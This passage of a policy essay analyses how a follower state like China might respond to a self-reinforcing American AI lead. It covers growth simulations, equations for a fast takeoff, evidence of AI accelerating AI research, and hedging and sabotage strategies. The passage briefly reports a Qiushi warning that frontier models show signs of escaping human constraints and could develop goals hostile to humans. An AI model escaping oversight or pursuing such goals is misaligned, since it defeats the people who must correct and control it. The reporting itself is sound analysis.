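Sytsma then tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and makes its hardware harder to expand, for instance through controls on chips and other supplies. "Ecosystem containment" limits the leader's markets, for instance through technical standards and rules on government purchases. The table shows how often each response prevented a hundredfold gap in runs that would otherwise have reached one.

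| Response begun at a fivefold gap | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The low success rate against self-reinforcing technology depends heavily on how strong Sytsma made the policies. Strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, but λx could be as high as 0.50 in these runs, so in most of them it stays positive and the lead keeps widening. A policy that cut λx further would do better, though it is hard to say how a follower could achieve that. The figures for runs without self-reinforcement are also less precise than they look, because they come from only about 80 runs.

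Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results support this best where technology reinforces itself. In that case, strong denial succeeds about 25% of the time if it begins early and 11.5% of the time if it begins at a fivefold gap. Without self-reinforcement, strong denial works about equally well over a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it succeeds three times as often as weak denial. A follower in that situation has more time, but weak denial may not be enough.

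The model tracks only the gaps between leader and follower, so slowing the leader has the same effect as speeding up the follower. A follower can lower λx by copying new methods faster or by obstructing the leader's research. For China, faster copying and more domestic chip production are probably more realistic than full-stack denial, since it could hardly deny the United States chips that American companies design.

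### Why the percentages are not probabilities

Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the draws assume self-reinforcing technology. Any positive λx makes the lead widen, so most of the widening comes from this choice. Among the draws without self-reinforcement, leads faded more than half the time. The 39% to 62% results are therefore not estimates of the chance that AGI will produce a hundredfold gap.

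Readers can replace Sytsma's 62% with their own estimate of the chance of self-reinforcement. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those (78%) reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the remaining 1,500 or so (about 5%) did. Readers who put that chance at 10% should therefore expect a hundredfold gap about 13% of the time. At 50%, they should expect one about 42% of the time.

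Even 13% is above the 9% threshold for racing in the earlier example, where exclusion was fifty times as bad as an unnecessary race and racing improved the state's chances by 20 percentage points. But the comparison is rough, because it assumes that AGI is certain to come and that a hundredfold gap means exclusion, although a much poorer country with nuclear weapons might still be able to protect itself. It also keeps Sytsma's ranges for everything else, some of which are questionable.

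The upper limit of 0.50 for λx comes from estimates that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times faster. Sytsma takes a fourfold speed-up, then assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. He has no direct evidence for the last figure, which is also the one a follower can change most. Parker Whitfill, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if OpenAI used each model to train the next, a fast follower could take the newest one and use it to train its own successor. AI would then be improving itself without necessarily widening the lead, and λx might not be positive. This works only if the follower can get the newest model.

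At the lower limit of −0.30, the technology gap takes 2.3 years to halve. Sytsma based this limit on how quickly the results of ordinary research lose their value. AI models have spread faster, with Chinese developers matching American releases after an average of seven months. The comparison is imperfect because x covers the technology of a whole economy, not just its best model, but the difference in speed could change whether the lead widens. Suppose β and ρ are both 0.5 and λz is −0.225, the middle of their ranges, and hardware is plentiful. If the technology gap halved every five years, λxλz would be about 0.03, far below the 0.25 needed to stop the lead from widening. If it halved every seven months, λxλz would be about 0.27, and the lead would fade.

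Sytsma also assumes that the rate of catching up stays constant however large the gap becomes. In practice, a country far behind has more to copy and more reason to copy it. Sytsma accepts that if catching up became faster as the gap grew, fewer leads would widen, and those that did would eventually stop widening at a very large but finite gap. In a fast takeoff, catching up could instead slow as the gap grew. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Forethought's article on outgrowing the world argued that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI systems did the secret research, because no human would know the secrets.

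The model also leaves out war, alliances and accidents caused by AI. An alliance could help either side, and an accident could destroy the leader's advantage. The model ignores trade, apart from flows of capital. Davidson's article for Forethought points out that if the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. A leader that depends on other countries' products will find it harder to leave them behind.

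Income per person is also an imperfect measure of national power. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so if American income per person were a hundred times China's, total American output would be about 25 times China's.

*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) also simulates the United States and China, but its results are more hopeful for the follower. America keeps its lead while AI only assists human workers. Once AI agents produce things on their own, China gradually narrows the gap and may overtake the United States under certain conditions, because growth then depends on how many agents a country has and how capable they are, and China improves quickly on both in the simulation. In Sytsma's simulations, the leader pulls away largely because a lead in technology often reinforces itself. Neither result is a forecast, but the difference between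 them shows that the outcome depends heavily on which country can expand and improve AI faster once AI does most of the work.

### What a follower should watch

The strongest reason to act early is that a widening lead grows slowly at first and then quickly. If the gap in log income doubles at a steady pace, a 10% lead takes about four doublings to become fivefold, but only one and a half more to become a hundredfold. Nearly three-quarters of the time to a hundredfold lead passes before the lead is even fivefold. A government that waits for national income figures to confirm the danger will have used up most of its time to act.

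Benchmark scores can falsely reassure a follower. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares developers whose spending on training grows exponentially with developers whose spending stays constant, while both benefit from better chips and algorithms. It proves that on any test with a maximum score, the gap between their scores eventually shrinks to nothing, however much more the leader spends. On a measure without a maximum, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap may last or grow forever.

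The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about the same skill. A model that gets 99% of tasks right looks almost as good as one that gets 99.5% right, but it fails twice as often. That difference may be decisive for a company that wants AI to run a long project alone, though someone who checks every short piece of an AI's work may hardly notice it. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that, under a standard scaling law, halving the failure rate takes about 90 times as much training compute.

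A follower with equally good models can still fall behind in other ways. Sytsma notes that DeepSeek-R1 narrowed the gap in capabilities through greater efficiency but did not narrow the gap in infrastructure. The Council of Economic Advisers recommends tracking investment and adoption as well as performance, because productivity figures lag. By its figures, private investment in AI between 2013 and 2024 totaled more than $470 billion in the United States and about $50 billion in the European Union.

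Totals like these show how large a lead is, but a follower also needs to know whether the lead is feeding itself. Four signs would be especially useful:

- Each new American model shortens the time to the next one, while Chinese developers given the same model gain much less from it. This would suggest that λx is positive.
- American developers improve their models with data from customers that nobody else can obtain, which would mean a high β.
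- Each improvement in the models brings a larger jump in their use in the United States than in China, which would mean that ρ favours the leader.
- Income from AI, and not just investors' money, pays for a growing share of new American data centres, which would mean that μ is rising.

A follower that saw only the last sign would probably have years to build more hardware or undercut the leader's prices. The first sign would be much more urgent, because even strong denial rarely stopped a self-reinforcing lead.

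## How a fast takeoff defeats a follower

A self-reinforcing lead is most dangerous if it grows within months. Sytsma's simulations covered 20 years, which would give many governments time to notice that they were losing and change course. In a fast takeoff, a follower would have far less time, and its lag could look normal until it was too late to change course.

### The same lag, a larger gap

If the leader's ability doubles every D months and the follower is L months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D). One way to measure ability is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks on which the model succeeds in half of its attempts. The table shows the gap for a follower seven months behind, and the lag that would keep the gap at a factor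 of two.

| Leader's doubling time | Gap with a 7-month lag | Lag that keeps the gap at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2 | 7 months |
| 3.6 months | 3.8 | 3.6 months |
| 1 month | 128 | 1 month |

The middle row is close to the present pace. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached 27 hours. A follower seven months behind would have a horizon of about seven hours. If the leader's horizon had been doubling every month, the follower's would be 13 minutes.

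When the leader speeds up, the gap grows for seven months, until the follower reaches the point where the leader sped up. The gap then stops growing unless the leader keeps accelerating.

To hold the gap steady, the follower has to shorten its lag in proportion to the leader's doubling time, but some of the lag is hard to shorten. If the leader's ability doubled every month, the roughly three months needed to train a model with a new method would alone put the follower behind by a factor of eight.

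### An equation for the follower

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower during a takeoff. The paper is about agreements to pause AI development, but the same equations describe a race. Capability runs from 0, where AI can do the engineering work of machine learning, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. With A for the leader's level, B for the follower's and t for time in months, Gan's baseline makes the follower advance each month by:

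dB/dt = a·2^(t/12)·10^B + δ·(A − B)

The first term is the follower's own research. It starts slowly (a is 0.0016), doubles every year as the follower gets more compute, and is ten times as fast at level 1 as at level 0 because better models help with research. The second term is spillover, which Gan calls diffusion. Each month the follower closes a fixed share δ of the gap, 10.6% in the baseline, by learning from the leader. Spillover stops if the follower catches up.

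Gan fitted a and δ to a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, the leader gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months, and the follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. To fit both the lag and the catch-up time, 81% of the follower's initial progress has to come from spillover. That share is derived from the group's judgements, not measured. In a simpler version of the model, a 12-month catch-up time implies a spillover share of 94% if the initial lag is four months and 58% if it is eight.

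Catching up takes longer than the lag because spillover fades as the gap closes. If the leader stops when the gap is G and the follower's own research adds a steady r each month, the follower catches up after ln(1 + δG/r)/δ months. This is twice the lag when spillover initially contributes about four times as much as the follower's own research.

The equation also shows why the lag is a poor warning sign. If the leader moves at a steady speed v, the gap changes by v − r − δG each month, so it settles at (v − r)/δ. The lag is then the gap divided by v, which cannot exceed 1/δ, or about nine months. If the leader doubled its speed, the gap would more than double, but the lag would stay within the same limit.

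In Gan's scenario the leader also accelerates, taking about 15 months to get halfway up the scale and only three more months to finish. The first row of the table below shows the equation's solution for a race in which neither side slows down. The other two rows show the solution when the follower has different resources.

| Follower, six months behind at the start | Its level when the leader reaches 1 | Its lag at that moment | Further time it needs to reach 1 |
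|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's baseline | 0.36 | 5 months | 9 to 10 months |
| No spillover | −0.01 | 19 months | 31 months |
| The leader's compute, but no spillover | 0.61 | 2 months | 2 months |

The baseline follower's lag shrinks from six months to five during the takeoff, but its capability gap grows elevenfold, from 0.06 to 0.64. A government that tracked only the lag would wrongly conclude that its strategy was working.

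The results depend on spillover continuing at the same rate. If the leader's company became more secretive as AI took over its research, the follower's result would fall between the first and second rows. A follower whose own research was stronger than Gan assumes would do better.

### When following fails

A follower can fall far behind for a few months without losing. Whether a fast takeoff shuts it out permanently depends on five conditions.

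| Condition | Is it necessary? |
|---|---|
| AI does most AI research | Yes, in practice |
| The leader's gains mostly stay inside its company | Yes |
| The leader uses the interval to shut the follower out | Yes |
| The follower lacks the compute to automate its own research | No, but it makes failure likelier |
| The warning comes too late | No, but it makes failure likelier |

Progress seems unlikely to speed up enough to defeat a follower unless research is automated. People cannot suddenly work ten times faster, and training more researchers takes years. A secret breakthrough by human scientists could put the leader far ahead once, but the follower would have only one discovery to copy.

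To stay ahead, the leader needs some secrecy, but not perfect secrecy. If the leader sold each new model on the day it was ready, the follower could use the same models as researchers in its own laboratories. In Gan's baseline, the follower still falls far behind even though leaks close about a tenth of the gap every month.

The leader must also use its lead. If it doesn't, Gan's baseline follower reaches the same level nine or ten months later and has lost little. In that time a hostile leader could cut off the follower's chip supply, sabotage its training runs or buy up the factories it depends on. The leader also has to keep control of its own systems. Astral Codex Ten argues that if an AI went from slightly above human level to godlike powers overnight, its developers would have no chance to debug it. Racing would not protect a follower from any resulting disaster.

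Either a shortage of compute or a late warning can defeat a follower. A country with as many chips as the leader may notice the danger too late to use them, while one that notices early may have too few chips to respond. A follower that has both compute and an early warning, and has prepared to switch to racing, would probably stay close to the leader. Even then, it might not be able to respond to a takeoff that lasted only weeks.

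### How much AI has sped up AI research

Time horizons have been growing faster, but without a sudden jump. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months. In January 2026, METR estimated 196 days over the whole record and 131 days since 2023. The latest estimate is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. METR changed its tasks between these estimates, so they are not strictly comparable.

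The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research and found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

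Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall rate of progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Progress comes from more training compute and better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total rate. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally and compute grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's rough estimate is a tenfold increase. Anthropic's staff informally reported an increase of about twelvefold.

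The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a less alarming explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and AI agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic may have made the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. If so, its acceleration would not be self-reinforcing. METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, which favours METR's explanation, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

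OpenAI reports heavy use of AI in research but has not shown how much faster its models improve as a result. In September 2026, it wrote in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. In a second *Research acceleration* post that November, it estimated that agents completed 46% of the two- to four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than measures like these, because people still choose what to work on and which results to trust.

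In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). AI systems help scientists design, train and debug the next models, which has also helped speed up launches. An executive's account of his own company is weaker evidence than an outside investigation like METR's.

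Another possible sign of acceleration is a faster fall in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, tested on OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the logarithmic measure OpenAI uses fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

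This apparent takeoff has an ordinary explanation. LessWrong user gw points out in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated human research and a lot of spare compute at once. The break also does not appear in two broader capability indexes, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers suggest that models may differ in how well they use long answers, which pretraining loss does not measure. Pretraining loss also leaves out gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

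AI also remains weaker at the parts of research that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The acceleration documented in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* is mostly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. But AI research involves a lot of programming, so this offers a follower only limited reassurance.

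On this evidence, AI is probably already speeding up research at one leading company, perhaps by a factor of two. The evidence does not yet show that the speed-up is self-reinforcing, but a follower that dismissed that possibility in 2024 should take it much more seriously now.

### What a follower can see

AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones, as the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. Wildeford adds that the companies run their AI with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as outside users do, so they can achieve more even with the same model.

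When a leader holds its models back, a follower is further behind than it appears. A follower seven months behind the public models is 11 months behind the leader if the leader keeps each model to itself for four months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the gap is then about eightfold instead of fourfold. The follower also gets its warning later. In Gan's scenario, the second half of the takeoff lasts three months, so a follower that learned about models three months late would see none of that half before the leader had finished.

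Followers that see only a leader's public models may already be missing its acceleration on a small scale. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The acceleration is clear only if one includes the company's internal models.

The companies still publish some useful information. Before its stock-market launch, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a doubling of the pace because of AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that publishing the loss figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. Pachocki published them anyway because he wanted developers to agree on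 safety limits, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's figures.

A follower therefore gets part of its warning from its rivals' safety work, which those rivals can withhold. Anthropic said its redactions of METR's report removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company would have more reason to redact as it came closer to a takeoff.

Other signs are harder to hide. A government can use sales records and satellite pictures to track the chips and electricity that data centres need. If a company moved much of its compute from customers to research, the customers might notice higher prices or tighter limits, though prices might also rise because the company had more orders than it could handle. Spies could find out more, but none of these sources would reveal how good the new models were.

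### Why a follower might survive

A takeoff could slow down because research needs compute as well as ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages: better models do more research work, more work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Progress at Anthropic doubled without being held back by a shortage of compute for experiments, which he takes as evidence that compute growth doesn't strictly limit progress. But a shortage could still slow progress later, and some new methods may work only in larger models. He calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

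This would help a follower less than it seems to, because Davidson still expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, even if progress does not keep accelerating. If the present pace only doubled, time horizons would double every 1.8 months, and a seven-month lag would mean about a fifteenfold gap. The gap would at least stop growing, which would give the follower time to adjust.

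Any shortage of compute also slows the follower's own research. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a country with equally good models but a tenth of the leader's research compute does research about a third as fast.

The second hope is that the leader's discoveries will leak. Gan calculates that halving the rate of spillover would lengthen the time to catch a halted leader from 12 months to only 14.9, so moderately better security would not stop a follower from catching up. A stolen model would help most, because it would contain everything the leader had trained into it before the theft. But it would soon be out of date. If ability doubled every month, a model that took two months to steal and set up would already be behind the leader's latest by a factor of four.

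A late follower also learns which methods work and can skip many failed experiments. This helps most when the follower is far behind, since it has more to learn from the leader. If progress stalled at some level, even briefly, the follower could catch up within about a year under Gan's assumptions.

The follower would still have to get through that year. A nuclear-armed state with its own chips and data centres has a good chance, because the leader would need years to build satellites and missile interceptors. A country that rents its computing power abroad could lose most of its AI as soon as the leader cut it off.

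## Following while keeping the option to sprint

A state that thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely but could not survive one can, instead of racing or simply following, follow while paying to stay ready for a sprint, an emergency switch to all-out frontier development. Economists call this a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. An oil company holds one when it leases land and waits for a higher oil price before drilling, and the yearly rent is the premium it pays for that option.

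### What the option is worth

In the earlier break-even example, where the loss from exclusion (L) was 50, the saving from not racing (G) was 1 and racing improved the state's chances (q) by 0.2, a government that was 85% sure there would be no decisive AGI still had to race. An option to sprint can change that answer. Let k be the premium as a share of G, and let w be the chance that a warning comes in time. If a sprint begun in time works as well as racing from the start, hedging is better than racing when:

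(1 − w)pqL < (1 − p)(1 − k)G

The left side is the expected loss from warnings that come too late, and the right side is the money saved. With p at 0.15 and k at 0.1, w has to be above 49%. False alarms raise the required w, because each one sets off a needless and expensive race. If there is a 20% chance of a false alarm that costs as much as racing, w has to be above 60%. These numbers are invented, and they make the hedge look better than it is, since a late sprint will usually achieve less than years of racing.

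### What a state has to keep ready

| Part of the option | Why it has to exist beforehand | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, in stock or in production | The leader may refuse to sell them | Weak |
| Electricity | New grid connections can take years | Strong |
| A team that has trained near-frontier models | People learn this by doing it | Strong |
| Intelligence on the leader | Spies and analysts need time to get established | Hard to judge from outside |
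| Authority to mobilise | Companies and ministries would otherwise argue over the chips | Probably strong |

Unused chips make a poor reserve because they become outdated. A follower does better to run its chips for factories and hospitals and reassign them in an emergency. But chips bought to serve customers may be spread over many small sites, and someone has to decide in advance which services would lose their chips.

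China has an advantage in electricity. It generated 31.7% of the world's power in 2023, more than twice the American total, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. Yang Jianlei makes the same point in a June 2026 essay in the Party journal *Hongqi Wengao*, but concedes that China still depends on others for high-end training chips.

Other states could run short of electricity before they run short of chips. In April 2026 OpenAI paused a project in north-east England that would have used between 8,000 and 31,000 AI chips. An essay by Zhou Li attributes the decision to British industrial electricity prices, which are about four times the American level, and to a wait of three to eight years for a grid connection.

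### Eighteen months of warning, and four

Warning time runs from the moment a follower recognises that the leader is pulling away to the point at which catching up is no longer possible. The option is worth having only if:

warning time > time to decide + time to gather compute + time to train

The table applies this test to two imaginary states. Three of the figures have some basis in fact, and the others are guesses. Stalin ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, the shortest wait for a grid connection in Britain is three years, and Epoch AI estimates that training a model with a new method takes about three months.

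| Step | Unprepared state | Prepared state |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | 3 months | 2 weeks |
| Gather compute | 36 months | 3 months |
| Train | 6 months | 3 months |
| Total | 45 months | 6.5 months |

With 18 months of warning, the prepared state has almost a year to spare, which it would need for failed experiments and a second training run, while the unprepared state is more than two years late.

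With four months' warning, even the prepared state fails. Deciding and training take three and a half months, which leaves two weeks to gather the compute. That is enough only if the chips are already in one working data centre with an experienced team on site, and keeping all this permanently ready costs most of what racing would. A state that expects warnings this short should either race or spend its money on defence.

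Eighteen months of warning is also optimistic. The whole takeoff lasts eighteen months in the scenario behind Gan's equation, so a follower would have to notice it on the first day. A follower with four months of warning would notice it when the leader was already two-fifths of the way up the scale.

However early its warning, a follower gains little from sprinting unless it can get close to the leader's compute. Suppose Gan's baseline follower begins preparing on the first day, keeps learning from the leader, and benefits from its extra compute after six and a half months. If it then has as much compute as the leader, the equation puts it at 0.81 when the leader reaches 1, less than a month behind. If it has only four times its previous compute, which doubles the speed of its own research, it reaches 0.40, compared with 0.36 without a sprint.

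### How states hedge with nuclear weapons

Several countries have kept the ability to build a nuclear bomb without building one. *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang, 2017) lists this approach, hedging, as one of four ways to pursue the bomb, alongside sprinting, hiding and sheltering behind a great power. According to a review by Shaw (2022), *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, Narang's 2022 book *Seeking the Bomb* divides hedgers into three kinds. Technical hedgers face no serious threat and simply develop useful technology. Insurance hedgers face a threat but have a protector, and would build a bomb if the protector abandoned them. Hard hedgers face a threat and have no protector, but lack agreement at home on building a bomb.

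Japan is Narang's clearest example of an insurance hedger. Its civilian nuclear industry gives it much of what a weapons programme would need, and the former defence minister Satoshi Morimoto called this a "latent deterrent". Whenever Japan's surroundings have become more dangerous, its leaders have hinted publicly that it might build a bomb. The United States has responded by renewing its promise to protect Japan, so Japan has benefited from having the option without building a bomb.

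An AI follower cannot count on the same benefit. A middle power that threatened to build its own AGI would not frighten Washington, because few people would believe it could. Threatening to switch to Chinese models might work better, but that is a threat to change supplier rather than to build AGI.

The larger difference is that a bomb built late still works, as the Soviet one did, but if a follower took two years to match today's best AI, its system might no longer be competitive. An AI hedger also has to keep training new models or its team will lose touch with the frontier, while a nuclear hedger can leave its preparations alone for a while.

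Narang's sprinters, such as the United States and the Soviet Union, were too large or advanced for anyone to stop. He expects most future candidates to hide their programmes because they are vulnerable to attack or economic pressure. China falls between these groups because nobody is likely to bomb its data centres, but the United States and its allies can restrict its access to chips.

### Is China hedging?

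China's official plans are about adopting AI. The AI Plus initiative sets targets for using AI but none for AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that Beijing was not racing to build AGI. They wrote that most influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, the leadership had not made it a national goal, and there was no sign of a Manhattan Project for it.

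Chinese laboratories are more ambitious. Tang Jie of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) calls recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI but also warns of its risks (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*). The company reportedly wants its next model to be "fully self-training" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). In September, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published "The Last AI Built by Humans", a five-stage route to self-improving AI (CNA, 2026, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*). Such plans suggest that these researchers think self-improvement is possible, but they are not evidence that anyone has automated research.

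The Party's own publications have begun to discuss the danger. On 16 November 2026 its theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It added that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and could even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the warning eleven days later.

Readers disagree about how much this means. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist in Chinese AI policy, calls it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. Others take it as the journal's opinion and not a change of policy. Some Chinese readers understand the phrase, *zhineng baofa*, more loosely as an "intelligence burst", which does not have to involve AI improving itself.

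The rest of the article supports the cautious reading. The warning takes up one sentence in a long list of problems that includes deepfakes and attacks on power grids. The article's remedies are better monitoring, help for developing countries and cooperation that starts with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief. They do not include a slowdown or Chinese preparation for an American takeoff. But the article describes AI as a self-improving technology whose limits are hard to predict, and it appeared in the leadership's own journal, so leaders who read it have less excuse for being surprised.

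Other official writing suggests that Beijing wants AGI on certain conditions. Fan Yaolin, a researcher at a centre under the industry ministry, argued in *Guangming Daily* that month that society needs AGI only if people can trace what it does, hold someone responsible and correct its mistakes. He rejects building it first and adding safeguards later. Yang is more impatient in his *Hongqi Wengao* essay. He regards "follower-style innovation" as a weakness and wants China to start leading, though he also insists that AI is only a tool.

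There are at least three ways to read this evidence. China may be hedging on purpose, with the state paying for adoption while the laboratories stay near the frontier. Or the laboratories may be pursuing AGI for their own reasons, giving Beijing an option to sprint that it never planned. Or adoption may itself be the route to AGI, in which case China is already racing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found developers in Wuhan who expect AGI to emerge from systems embedded across a whole city and learning from everything people do there.

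The second reading fits the evidence best. A government that was deliberately hedging would want a plan for pooling its chips, because chips are what China most lacks for a sprint. Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise its compute. It might keep such a plan secret, but it could not easily hide the data centres. The Wuhan developers may believe in their route, but one city's projects are weak evidence of the leadership's intentions.

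An option to sprint could be useful even if a state acquired it by accident. China has experienced teams, plenty of electricity and a government that can give orders to companies, but in an emergency it would have to improvise a supply of chips.

### Insurance that needs no sprint

A state that expects too little warning to sprint can prepare to live through a rival's lead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), proposes this for the United States. The strategy is named for riding out an attack and draws on the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's fast-changing AI weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many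 choices open as possible.

The idea suits a follower at least as well as a leader. China could protect its nuclear deterrent, move its networks to post-quantum encryption, and make sure its power stations can run without connected software. Most of these measures would also help against criminals and accidents, so the money would not be wasted if AGI never came. They would also work even if nobody recognised a takeoff in time.

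One objection is that a country can prepare only for attacks it can imagine. If the leader's systems invent new attacks every month, a defender with weaker AI has to find and close every gap, because the attacker needs only one. Resilience also doesn't stop a rival from growing richer, so a country that survived every attack could still end up with a hundredth of the leader's income. The strategy therefore works best for a state that doubts AGI will be decisive and wants protection against being partly wrong. A small country would struggle to afford it.

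A follower could instead threaten to sabotage the leader, as Hendrycks and his co-authors propose in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The idea appeals to the weaker side because sabotaging a project should be cheaper than matching it.

RAND researchers have attacked the proposal repeatedly, beginning with Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr sums up their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*:

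- Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible.
- Neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war.
- No obvious line marks the point at which to attack.
- A state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could prevent it, which gives both sides a reason to hurry.

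The first objection is weaker than it looks, because a saboteur doesn't have to destroy every site if a few hold the chips for the leader's most important training run, and can corrupt a model without missiles. The last two objections are harder to answer. If nobody knows where the line is, the leader may cross it by accident, or the follower may wait for clearer evidence until it is too late. The follower also needs the same early warning that a sprint would have needed.

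Sabotage may happen even if it deters nobody. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the contest between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which betrayal is each side's best choice whatever the other does. Both economies would grow fastest if the two cooperated, but if the game is played only once, both choose sabotage. Rivals who expect to meet again have more reason for restraint, because each can punish the other later, but that reason disappears if one of them believes AGI will end the game. The threat of sabotage is therefore least reliable when a follower would want it.

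### When preparations look like a race

A rival cannot easily tell a hedge from the start of a sprint, because a racing state would also want a reserve of chips, a large data centre with spare power and a law that lets the government take over private compute. In the exercises described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played American officials who learn from intelligence reports that China has approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Real officials would probably have less information. They might see only the chips, the data centre and the law, and have to guess whether the other government had ordered a sprint.

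Some Americans already treat China's ability to sprint as a threat in itself. Aschenbrenner wrote in "The Free World Must Prevail," a section of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that once the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI," it has a clear path to being competitive. Anyone who believes this will see a hedge as a reason to tighten chip controls. China could then lose some of the chips the hedge was meant to secure.

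Nuclear hedgers have ways to calm such fears. Japan has an American security guarantee, and international inspectors visit its nuclear plants. In 2009 the strategist Thomas Schelling imagined a further step, a schedule of how many weapons each government could produce and how quickly, with inspections designed around it. Shaw notes that the difficulty of measuring how close a state is to a bomb was an obstacle. An AI version would be even harder, because the same chips can run a hospital's software one week and train a frontier model the next.

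A follower can still start with the preparations that are least alarming to rivals. Power stations, engineers and better defences have obvious peaceful uses, and chips at work in hundreds of factories look less threatening than the same number in one guarded building. But scattered chips take longer to gather, so a state that wants to be ready to sprint on four months' warning has to concentrate them beforehand. That would give its rival good reason to think the sprint had begun.

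## How the leader reacts when a follower closes in: DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3

A follower can alarm its rival just by releasing a good model, even if it isn't preparing to sprint. DeepSeek did this with R1 in January 2025, and Moonshot did it with Kimi K3 in July 2026. Each time, American share prices fell, companies and officials responded within days, and the US government tightened its restrictions some months later.

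### DeepSeek-R1, January 2025

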